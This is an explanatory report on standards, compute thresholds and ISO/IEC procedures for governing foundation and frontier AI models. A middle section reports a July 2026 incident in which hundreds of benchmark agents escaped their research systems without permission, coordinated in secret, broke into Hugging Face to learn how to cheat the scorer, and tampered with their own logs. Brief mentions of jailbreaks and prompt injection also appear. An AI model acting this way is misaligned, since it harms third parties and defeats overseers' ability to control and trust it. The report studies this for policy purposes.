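# Standards and Collaboration in the Governance of Foundation and Frontier AI Models

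## Foundation models, frontier models and standards: the basic terms

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many others can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. The most capable foundation models of their time are called frontier models. Because some of them may have dangerous abilities, governments and companies have begun to write rules specifically for them. Some of those rules are standards, documents in which a specialised body sets out an agreed way to do, measure or describe something. Engineers have long relied on standards for plugs, shipping containers and toys, but their use for AI is recent.

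### From training to product

A language model is a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) used to predict what comes next in a text. The developer starts with random numbers and feeds the model text, much of it from the web. The developer compares each prediction with the word that followed and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many corrections, the model has learned grammar, facts and programming languages, though nobody programmed them in. In a second, shorter round of training, the developer uses example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

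The trained model still has to be turned into a product. A bank that wants a customer-service assistant can train the model further on its own records (fine-tuning), or it can leave the weights unchanged and give the model written instructions and access to the bank's documents. It can rent access to the developer's servers or, if the developer has released the weights, run a copy itself. The developer trains the model, the deployer (here the bank) uses it in a service, and the user is the customer who types in a question. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, calls the developer the "provider". Often the bank buys the assistant from a software firm that built it on the developer's model. One company can also hold several roles, as OpenAI does when it offers its own models through ChatGPT.

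Flaws in a foundation model, such as bias, can pass to the applications built on it. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, distinguish intrinsic bias, which a model picks up from its training data, from extrinsic bias, which arises in use, for instance through the wording of a prompt. A biased recruitment tool that one firm trained for itself harms that firm's applicants, whereas an intrinsic bias in a foundation model can recur in every recruitment tool built on it. The deployer can do little about such a bias because it usually never sees the training data, and the developer often cannot know where the model will be used. Developers also update their models frequently, so a deployer's test results from last month may not apply to the current version.

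"General-purpose AI model" is the AI Act's term for roughly the same class as foundation models. Under the Act, such a model shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. "Frontier model" is a narrower term. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) defines frontier systems as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities", following a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues.

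That definition combines two properties, high capability and danger, that do not always occur together. High capability is relative to the rest of the field, so the frontier moves. OpenAI's GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020, and more capable models now run on a laptop. Danger is not relative in the same way, because a model that can give real help to someone building a biological weapon keeps that ability after newer models overtake it. Anyone who writes a rule for frontier models therefore has to choose between a threshold that moves with the field and a fixed one, whether it is based on the computing power used in training or the abilities shown in tests. Writers also use "frontier" loosely. Roberts and Ziosi have the word in their title but study language models in general, so their findings do not necessarily apply to the few most capable models.

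### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from *Standardization and related activities* (2004), the common vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Most people cite it as Guide 2, and it was still current after a review in August 2024. It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. The document is meant for repeated use and aims at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". Consensus here means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, so it does not require unanimity.

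According to a note to the definition, which the Croatian Standards Institute reproduces, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. This is easier for a toaster than for a model whose abilities recently surprised its own developer, because there are few consolidated results about such a model.

Many people use the word "standard" more widely. The W3C, the consortium that writes the web's technical specifications, distinguishes formal standards, which pass through a recognised body's approval process, from informal standards and private specifications in *What are the different types and categories that may result*. Roberts and Ziosi quote a definition by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli that would also cover the rules of business consortia and open-source communities. They reject it because it covers too many kinds of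 document for a focused analysis. That seems right, because a consortium's guidance and an ISO standard differ in who could object to them before publication.

Standards also differ in what they fix. Terminology standards fix words and codes; the three-letter currency codes on an airline ticket, EUR or JPY, come from one. Measurement standards fix metrics and points of reference. The simplest metric definition in AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, a guide from a British programme on AI standards, is the one behind A4 paper: the long side is √2 times the short side, so that half a sheet has the same shape as the whole. Process standards set out how to work, as with good practice in a food factory, and count as management-system standards when they cover how an organisation runs itself. Performance standards fix the result that a product has to reach in a test, for example how accurate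 a medical device must be before doctors can safely use it. (There are also interface standards, which make a plug fit a socket.)

A standard's type limits what compliance with it can show. The Croatian Standards Institute's *Types of standards* defines a testing standard as one concerned with test methods, while a product standard contains requirements for fitness for purpose. A laboratory that follows a testing standard learns only how a product scored, and someone else must decide whether the score is good enough. A process standard describes the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, requires a company to show that it can evaluate and mitigate risks, but a company that meets this requirement can still release a dangerous model.

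### Laws, codes, benchmarks and company policies

Standards are voluntary by default, while a law binds everyone it covers and can be made only by a legislature or an agency that a legislature has empowered. A law can also refer to a standard. In the EU, for example, a company that follows certain European standards is legally presumed to meet the duties those standards cover. Such a reference can explain how to fulfil a legal duty but cannot extend that duty, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper that makes the business case for standards.

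A code of practice sets out how a group of companies should behave, and it doesn't need the backing of a standards body. The EU has one for general-purpose models, and the International Chamber of Commerce describes it as a bridge until formal standards are available. A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as several hundred programming problems, with a scoring method. Anyone can publish one. It produces a score but doesn't set a passing mark, so a standards body would have to adopt it and add one to make it part of a performance standard.

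A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it. Frontier safety frameworks, in which developers tie dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards, began as company policies. In practice, all these documents are aimed at the same readers. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, some of whom said that few companies adopt formal standards partly because industry consortia and government testing institutes already publish guidance, benchmarks and reports that serve much the same purpose.

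### The bodies that write standards

ISO and IEC are private organisations whose members are, in effect, countries. ISO's members are national standards bodies and IEC's are national electrotechnical committees, and national delegations have what Fort calls an equal vote. Companies have no vote, but their experts take part through national delegations. The two organisations work on AI through a joint committee, SC 42, which first met in April 2018. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), lists SC 42's chair as American and its working-group heads as coming from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

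The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). The other members join in the technical work, but only states vote in ITU's governing assemblies. Fort reports complaints that lax procedures have let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some large US companies have dropped out as a result.

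The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. Its standards are voted on by individual engineers or, in some projects, by companies. Fort does not regard it as truly international because Americans are heavily over-represented.

Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. Their members are also national bodies, and the votes of larger countries carry more weight. The cover page of ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2006), the European edition of Guide 2, states that members must give each European standard the status of a national standard without alteration. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, was set up in 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to the ITU.

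ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, admits companies, universities and public bodies directly. These members vote on most of its documents themselves, though a full European standard also goes to the national standards bodies. Membership of the standards organisations overlaps. The Croatian Standards Institute, for example, belongs to ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

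Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, service or organisation meets a standard. Methods include testing and inspection, and ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives the regular check of fire extinguishers as an example of the latter. Certification is a written assurance, strictly speaking from an independent body, that the requirements are met. In accreditation, an accreditation body, usually a national one, confirms that a laboratory or certification body is competent.

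Toy safety in the United States shows how the parts fit together. ASTM International, a private standards body, writes the toy-safety standard F963. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, has made the standard mandatory, with some exceptions. One is a section that only restates an existing rule, according to CPSC's *ASTM F 963 Chart*. A company that wants to sell a painted wooden train for four-year-olds sends samples to a laboratory that CPSC has accepted. The laboratory must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, a standard on the competence of testing laboratories. The body that accredits it must have signed an international mutual recognition arrangement, according to the copy of the federal rule at CustomsMobile. The laboratory tests the train, including the paint for lead. The manufacturer or importer, rather than the laboratory, then issues a Children's Product Certificate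 based on the results.

Even here, some toys are exempt from outside testing. F963 covers toys for children under 14, but the duty to test and certify applies only to products primarily for children 12 or younger, according to CPSC's *Toy Safety*. A toy for 13-year-olds may therefore have to meet the standard without being tested by an outside laboratory. Small-batch manufacturers that register with the agency can also avoid outside testing for some of the rules, according to CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing*.

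Management-system certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, work differently. A certification body, not ISO, audits the organisation and issues the certificate. ISO strongly recommends that certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard written for them, but its *How to become a certification body* lets each body decide whether to seek accreditation. Certificates for the same standard can therefore be based on quite different amounts of checking.

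### Four problems that standards address

The political scientists Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, use two distinctions to classify the reasons for having standards. The first is between coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination problem, everyone gains by making the same choice, and nobody gains by departing from it once all have made it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none defected. The second distinction is between the effects of physical things and technology and the effects of public policy. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of problem. Most of the examples below come from Roberts and Ziosi.

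| Problem | Incentive | Outside AI | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical interconnection | Coordination | Railway tracks of different gauges do not join | Moving models and data between cloud services |
| Transactional interconnection | Coordination | Standard contracts | Shared licences for open models and datasets |
| Physical externality | Prisoner's dilemma | Pollution | Harm from an unsafe model |
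| Policy externality | Prisoner's dilemma | One country's rules affect firms abroad | Foreign developers have to adjust to EU rules |

Frontier safety is mainly a problem of the two externalities. A developer that spends three more months testing whether its model can help attackers bears the whole cost of the delay. If it skips the tests and the model helps somebody break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. The developer also loses through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so the dilemma is weaker than the textbook version. But the incentive to skip the tests would disappear only if the developer's loss matched the harm, and some of the harms that worry governments are larger than any company could pay for.

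The policy externality arises because a model trained in one country can reach users in most others over the internet. Weak requirements in one country expose other countries to the risk, while strict ones impose costs on foreign companies, which may then face different tests in each market. A common standard can reduce both problems if governments accept it.

Interconnection matters less because, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, different companies' models have little need to work together, except for open-source models. Developers might well adopt a common format for test results unprompted, since it would spare them all some duplicate work. Companies agree on a rail gauge or a plug because incompatible products do not sell, but Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards against externalities typically need a push from regulation, reputation or commercial advantage. Without any of these, a safety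 standard for frontier models would depend on the goodwill of the companies it slows down.

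## Why these models are singled out, and how the line is drawn

The European Union and California have begun to supply such a push through regulation aimed at a small number of models. Developers whose models pass a certain size have duties there that other software makers do not. Lawmakers need a reason to single out these developers, because the law on medical devices or hiring already applies to a company that uses AI for either. They also need a threshold that lets a developer tell, before training a model, whether the rules will cover it, and that has proved harder to find.

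### The case for separate rules

One argument for singling out foundation models is that many products depend on a few of them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the term "foundation model", observed that almost all leading language-processing systems of the time were adapted from a few models, such as Google's BERT. The paper called this homogenization. It lets one improvement reach every product built on the shared model, but it also makes that model a single point of failure. Bias in the model can carry over into recruitment tools built on it, for example, and correcting the model once takes less work than correcting every tool.

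This argument applies to widely used models, however, which are not necessarily the most capable. BERT was much smaller than the largest models of 2021, yet Google's search engine, with some 4 billion users, relied on it. A rule based on dependence alone would count users or products, so it might not cover a very capable model that few people use.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued for regulating the most capable models specifically. Rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power grids, apply to known users in known settings. They argued that such rules would leave some of the most severe risks uncovered, partly because developers do not know in advance what a model will be able to do. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as the developer adds data and computing power, but some abilities, such as modular arithmetic or answering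 questions in Farsi, have improved quite suddenly. Researchers dispute how much of this suddenness comes from how they score the tests. Users also discover more abilities after release, and found, for instance, that a model often solves a problem better when asked to reason step by step.

Developers also struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is public. They train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will later read. The same output is often useful in one setting and harmful in another, and writing a company newsletter takes the same skill as writing a propaganda leaflet.

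Finally, capabilities spread. In 2023, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could make it. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. A Stanford team then used outputs from an OpenAI model to train an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues don't claim these cases are typical, and they consider some of the spread harmless or even beneficial. They say other developers commonly match a newly announced result within one or two years.

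Another argument for singling out these models is practical, since few companies can afford to train a leading model and all of them need large numbers of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for computing power as a point of control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. A regulator can find and count it, and the few firms that supply it can refuse a customer. An agency can hope to follow a dozen developers closely, but not every bank and hospital that uses their models.

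### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 allows a partial test of these arguments. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which some tasks may have no solution, to measure how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran the models as agents, which take one action after another with little human help. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no permission to use the internet and had weaker safeguards than the company's public products. They exploited flaws in OpenAI's research systems, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded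 four private code repositories.

No human had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were supposed to work separately but had turned a shared file store into a message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged 70,000 messages there, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The independent firms, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers obtained by cheating. The attack gained them nothing, because the scorer in OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer.

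OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent use the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

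This is good evidence that a developer can fail to notice what its own model is doing. It is weaker evidence that abilities arrive unexpectedly, because OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack, and the unexpected part was the collaboration. The episode also provides little evidence about misuse after release, since no user had misused the model behind most of the attack. But that model was for internal use only, so a rule that took effect only at a product's launch would have come too late.

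The incident's only evidence on the spread of capabilities is OpenAI's forecast that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be comparable. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its problem as everyone's, but the forecast fits the record that Anderljung and colleagues describe. If the forecast is right, regulators will soon lose the advantage of having only a few developers to oversee. The incident supports the argument from dependence only indirectly, because hundreds of copies of one model behaved in the same harmful way but none was part of a customer's product.

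The practical argument is the strongest, because only OpenAI could have isolated the agents properly or acted on the warnings in May.

### Where the laws draw the line

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation. As a first approach, they suggested using the amount of computation in training, and mentioned 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), perhaps more than any developer had used by then. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 of them in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips a week at full speed.

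Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for such models. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers can give early notice because they reserve computing capacity well before training. They must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

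A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line but has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Although this route is meant to be about capability, the criteria for designation in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* begin with measures of size, namely the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used in training.

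The Commission can also change the threshold, and *Recital 111* says that it should adjust it over time and supplement it with benchmarks. It is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the price of computation also halves roughly every two years, on the estimate they cite, so a fixed threshold covers ever smaller companies, which is a reason to raise it. If models just above the threshold turn out to be harmless, that is another reason to raise it.

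California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained one or begun to, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer can therefore fall under the law before it releases anything. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

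SB 53 adds a revenue test. Every frontier developer has to publish a report on its model, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, also has to report on the catastrophic risks it has assessed under its own written framework. This spares small firms the more expensive duties. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, and a start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train a model as dangerous as any other developer's without counting as "large". The legislature may revise these definitions, and California's technology department has to advise it on them every year.

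### Working out a model's training compute

A reader who knows two numbers about a model can estimate its training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict each one, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

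6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The training compute for Meta's model was nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's and New York's. EU law therefore presumes that the model has systemic risk, but California law doesn't classify it as a frontier model. With the same number of parameters, the model would have passed the EU's threshold after about 4 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training, and would have needed about 41 trillion to pass the two states' threshold.

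The estimate is less certain for a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only part of its network. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both lines, while counting only those used for each token gives 6 × 10^24, which is below both. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) criticises existing policies for leaving this open and recommends counting all the parameters. A law that refers to operations is more naturally read as referring to those the computer performed, which gives the smaller figure.

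Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure compute, but they do not think the details are critical because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. That is reasonable for small discrepancies, but the two answers in the example above differ by a factor of 20, which is more than two years of growth at that rate. A measurement standard could settle this fairly easily, since it would only have to specify how to count it.

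### Does computing power track danger?

Hooker calls the existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and notes that no government has justified its choice of figure. Her main objection is that small models keep catching up with large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters roughly doubled their average score in two years, from about 39% to 77%. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. These comparisons weaken the case for compute thresholds less than they seem to, because compute depends on tokens as well as parameters, and a small model trained on far more text can have used a good deal of computation. Still, much of the improvement comes from better data and training methods, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. Nor does a FLOP count distinguish a model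 with safety training from one without.

Her strongest example is a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used six times that amount but did not appear to be much more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

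Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. It correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, as does error with capability and capability with risk. They defend it only as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. They say capability tests should then determine what safeguards a model needs. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users for special duties. Compute is a practical filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model.

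On this point Heim and Koessler seem to have the stronger argument, at least for light duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that the harm done by a bad proxy depends on what it triggers. Little is lost if a harmless model crosses the line and its developer has to register it, but banning its release would need much better evidence. Hooker instead proposes a line set at a percentile of each year's models, and an index of several performance measures. But a moving line would stop covering dangerous models once others overtook them, and nobody can measure a model's performance before training it.

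Another criticism, made in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that thresholds reward developers for using less compute. Heim and Koessler reply that, with a given algorithm, a developer who deliberately stays below the threshold ends up with a less capable model. They think better algorithms weaken this link between compute and capability only gradually.

Thresholds based on training compute are now harder to defend because developers can improve a model's answers after training, by letting it reason at length or by drawing many answers and choosing the best. This extra computation doesn't count towards training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold could therefore become as powerful as one above it. The effect has limits, since a model as capable as GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times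 the usual computation. Regulators cannot simply add this computation to the total, because a model's legal status would then depend on how each customer ran it. The paper suggests pairing the 10^26 threshold with a second, lower one, which seems workable but would cover more models.

The July incident fits this criticism. OpenAI reports that the agents behind most of the attack used "an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort", and some had reasoning budgets far larger than those of its public products. The same model on a normal budget has the same training compute but may well be less dangerous.

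Developers can also stay under the compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can come close to the large one's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Fine-tuning can also add abilities, and it typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The AI Act's recitals partly address this by including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because fine-tuning added little compute and companies that adapt a model would have to measure it repeatedly. That advice looks harder to defend now that OpenAI refers to "frontier RL training runs", which are large runs of reinforcement learning done after the main run.

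Outsiders often cannot do this calculation. It is possible for Llama because Meta published both numbers. OpenAI describes the model behind the July attack as "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol", which is too vague to yield a figure. A regulator can demand the number, but independent researchers must then rely on the regulator or the company to say which models are covered.

These are reasons to draw the line by capability instead, as companies do in their own safety frameworks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) finds that capabilities are a better proxy for risk than compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself. But a capability line depends on test results, and in July the agents spent most of their effort deceiving a test's scorer and even tampered with the logs of their own actions. A developer could also test half-heartedly to stay below the line. Training compute is a poorer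 measure of danger, but a model cannot change it by behaving differently during a test.

### Risk in use, and the word "frontier"

Some critics doubt that risk belongs to a model at all. Hooker argues that it arises from the whole system, which includes the model, its tools, the other models it works with and the people who use it. This is plainly right for many harms, such as bias that arises in use, and Heim and Koessler agree that rules against these harms should not depend on compute alone. They say the same of most requirements in a full set of AI rules. The AI Act regulates high-risk uses separately.

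The attack on Hugging Face partly supports Hooker's argument. It took hundreds of agents, a shared file store, weak safeguards and very large reasoning budgets, and the same model on its own might have done no harm. But OpenAI had assembled that system itself for a test, so rules on how customers use AI would not have applied.

Gina Helfrich objects that the word "frontier" diverts attention from the harms AI already causes. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* similarly warns that people who work on AI safety may neglect near-term risks. Cohere develops models and has a commercial interest in where the thresholds are set, but that does not make the worry unfounded. Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, pointed out in 2024 that the thresholds left out almost every model then in use, even though those models already produced toxic text and leaked private data.

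Anderljung and colleagues anticipated the objection, writing that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems and that frontier rules should be only one part of a wider policy. Hooker was one of their co-authors, though the paper states that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. The contrast between present and hypothetical harms is also less sharp now that a frontier model has broken into a real company. The objection still applies to staffing. Hooker describes a severe shortage of people in government with AI experience, and an evaluator who spends the year on a few frontier models is not examining the systems that screen job applicants.

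## How an international standard is written, and which ones apply to these models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify a test or a scale for rating risks. Standards bodies could supply both. Their procedures determine who writes a standard, who can block it and how long the work may take.

For ISO and IEC, those procedures are in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. This year's edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) replaces several overlapping rulebooks and has applied since 5 October 2026. SC 42 has barely begun work on ISO/IEC 26200, a possible standard on evaluating large language models, and will have to follow the new edition.

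### From proposal to publication

A committee can start with an optional preliminary stage for subjects that are not ready for a timetable. ISO/IEC 26200 seems to have moved back to this stage. ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that on 9 December 2025 it was a formal proposal on which voting had closed. By 27 January 2026, ISO/IEC listed it as preliminary work, so the members had presumably not accepted the proposal as it stood. Under the new rules, preliminary work lapses if it does not become a formal proposal within 24 months.

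A national standards body, another committee or one of certain partner organisations can make the formal proposal, preferably with a first draft. The committee's participating members, or P-members, then vote on it. P-members are countries that have agreed to work on the committee's projects and vote on them. Other countries may follow as observers. The ballot lasts 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens it. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the proposal, and at least five of those in favour (four in a small committee) must name experts to do the work. A vote against counts only if it comes with a written reason, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge the quality of that reason.

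Experts write the working draft in a working group. Most of them sit in a personal capacity, so an engineer nominated by the British standards body does not speak for Britain. AI companies' staff can influence the text most directly at this stage. The group works by consensus, and no country votes on the working draft.

All P-members and observers then receive a committee draft and have 8 to 16 weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment. It may circulate several drafts before the chair decides that the P-members have reached consensus. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle it. Opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.

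At the next stage, all national members, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. Members who vote against it must give technical reasons, and no member may make its approval conditional on changes to the text. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO and IEC publish it. Otherwise the working group revises it, and the national members usually have another six weeks to vote on a final draft. They can only accept or reject this draft, because the rules forbid technical changes at that point. The committee keeps any comments for the next revision.

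### How the votes add up

An enquiry draft or a final draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments do not count. As ISO explains, the total includes votes from countries that took no part in developing the standard.

The one-quarter limit on votes against is often the harder condition to meet. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) gives the committee's number of P-members as 40 in one place and 45 in another. If 40 of them vote, 27 in favour and 13 against, the draft meets the two-thirds condition, which requires 27 votes. But 13 is 32.5% of 40, so the draft fails unless 12 other countries also vote in favour, which would make the 13 a quarter of 52 votes. If only the 40 P-members vote, the draft can pass with at most ten votes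 against.

Each country has one vote, whether or not it has a frontier developer. The United States therefore cannot block a draft alone, but a dozen or so countries voting together can.

### How long a project may take

ISO has replaced its development tracks of different lengths with a single limit, according to the summary of changes it sent to its members in May (ISO, 2026). ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that does not reach the approval stage, where members vote on the final draft, within 36 months. They also cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before that limit. An international standard can have one extension of up to 12 months. Projects that already have an extension move to 36 months plus 12, according to a Japanese briefing on the new rules (JISC/JSA, 2026).

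Voting and commenting take a fairly small part of that time. The usual periods are 12 weeks for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry draft and six for the final draft, or 38 weeks in total. With a short first ballot, no committee draft and no technical changes after the enquiry, the total is 20 weeks. Most of the remaining time goes on drafting, meetings and editing.

The whole process can take more than four years, as it did for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019, approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the work was under way, and the standard came out in December 2023, 38 months after the plan was approved.

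Each new standard gets a "stability date", at most five years after publication for a first edition, by which the committee must confirm, revise or withdraw it. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years. From May 2027, these dates replace ISO's older system of periodic reviews. A committee can begin a revision at any time, but the revision is a new project and goes through the drafting and voting stages again.

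### Quicker documents and other procedures

ISO and IEC also publish documents that need less agreement. For each one in the table, the committee's P-members approve the text in an eight-week ballot, and countries outside the committee have no vote. In most cases the P-members also vote on whether to start the work.

| Document | Needed to approve | Can it contain requirements? | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
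| Technical specification (TS) | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Yes | Renewable |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Simple majority | Yes | Six years at most |
| Technical report (TR) | Simple majority | No, information only | Renewable |

A committee can publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when it could not agree on a full standard. Competing specifications can coexist as long as they do not conflict with an international standard. A publicly available specification is for an urgent need, and it can be a document that an outside organisation has already published. The chair can start the ballot on a publicly available specification without first asking the committee, so an industry group's test method could become an ISO/IEC document within months.

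An international workshop agreement comes from an open workshop instead of a committee. It lasts at most six years, after which ISO must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it.

The lighter procedure is not always faster. SC 42 agreed in October 2021 to ballot a proposal on unwanted bias in machine learning, and the resulting technical specification, TS 12791, came out in 2024. SC 42 took about as long to produce its full standards on impact assessment and on auditors.

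ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and study groups of governments and companies draft them. On most technical subjects, a study group agrees on a text and opens a four-week "last call". If nobody sends a substantial comment, the text is approved. If a Recommendation involves regulation or policy, governments decide. At least 70% of the states that reply to a consultation must support considering the text, and it fails if any state at the deciding meeting opposes it. At ISO, a single government could not block a text.

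At IEEE, a working group writes the draft and a separate balloting group votes on it. At least 75% of the balloting group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting for or against must be in favour. The drafters respond to objections, then send the changed text and any unresolved objections back to the balloting group. IEEE's standards board makes the final decision. Because the voters are engineers or companies, countries don't have to work out a national position first.

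### The standards that exist for AI

SC 42 had published 32 documents by September 2024 and was working on another 44, according to its business plan. Most of them apply to AI in general. The table below lists those most relevant to foundation and frontier models, along with some from IEEE and ETSI, but none is limited to frontier models. It separates standards for the model, the product built on it and the organisation responsible, because meeting a standard for one of these gives customers little information about the others.

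| Document | Subject | What it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Concepts and terms | Vocabulary for all three | Published 2022; work on generative AI amendments by 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | Organisation | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Organisation | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment | Product and the people it affects | Published 2025 |
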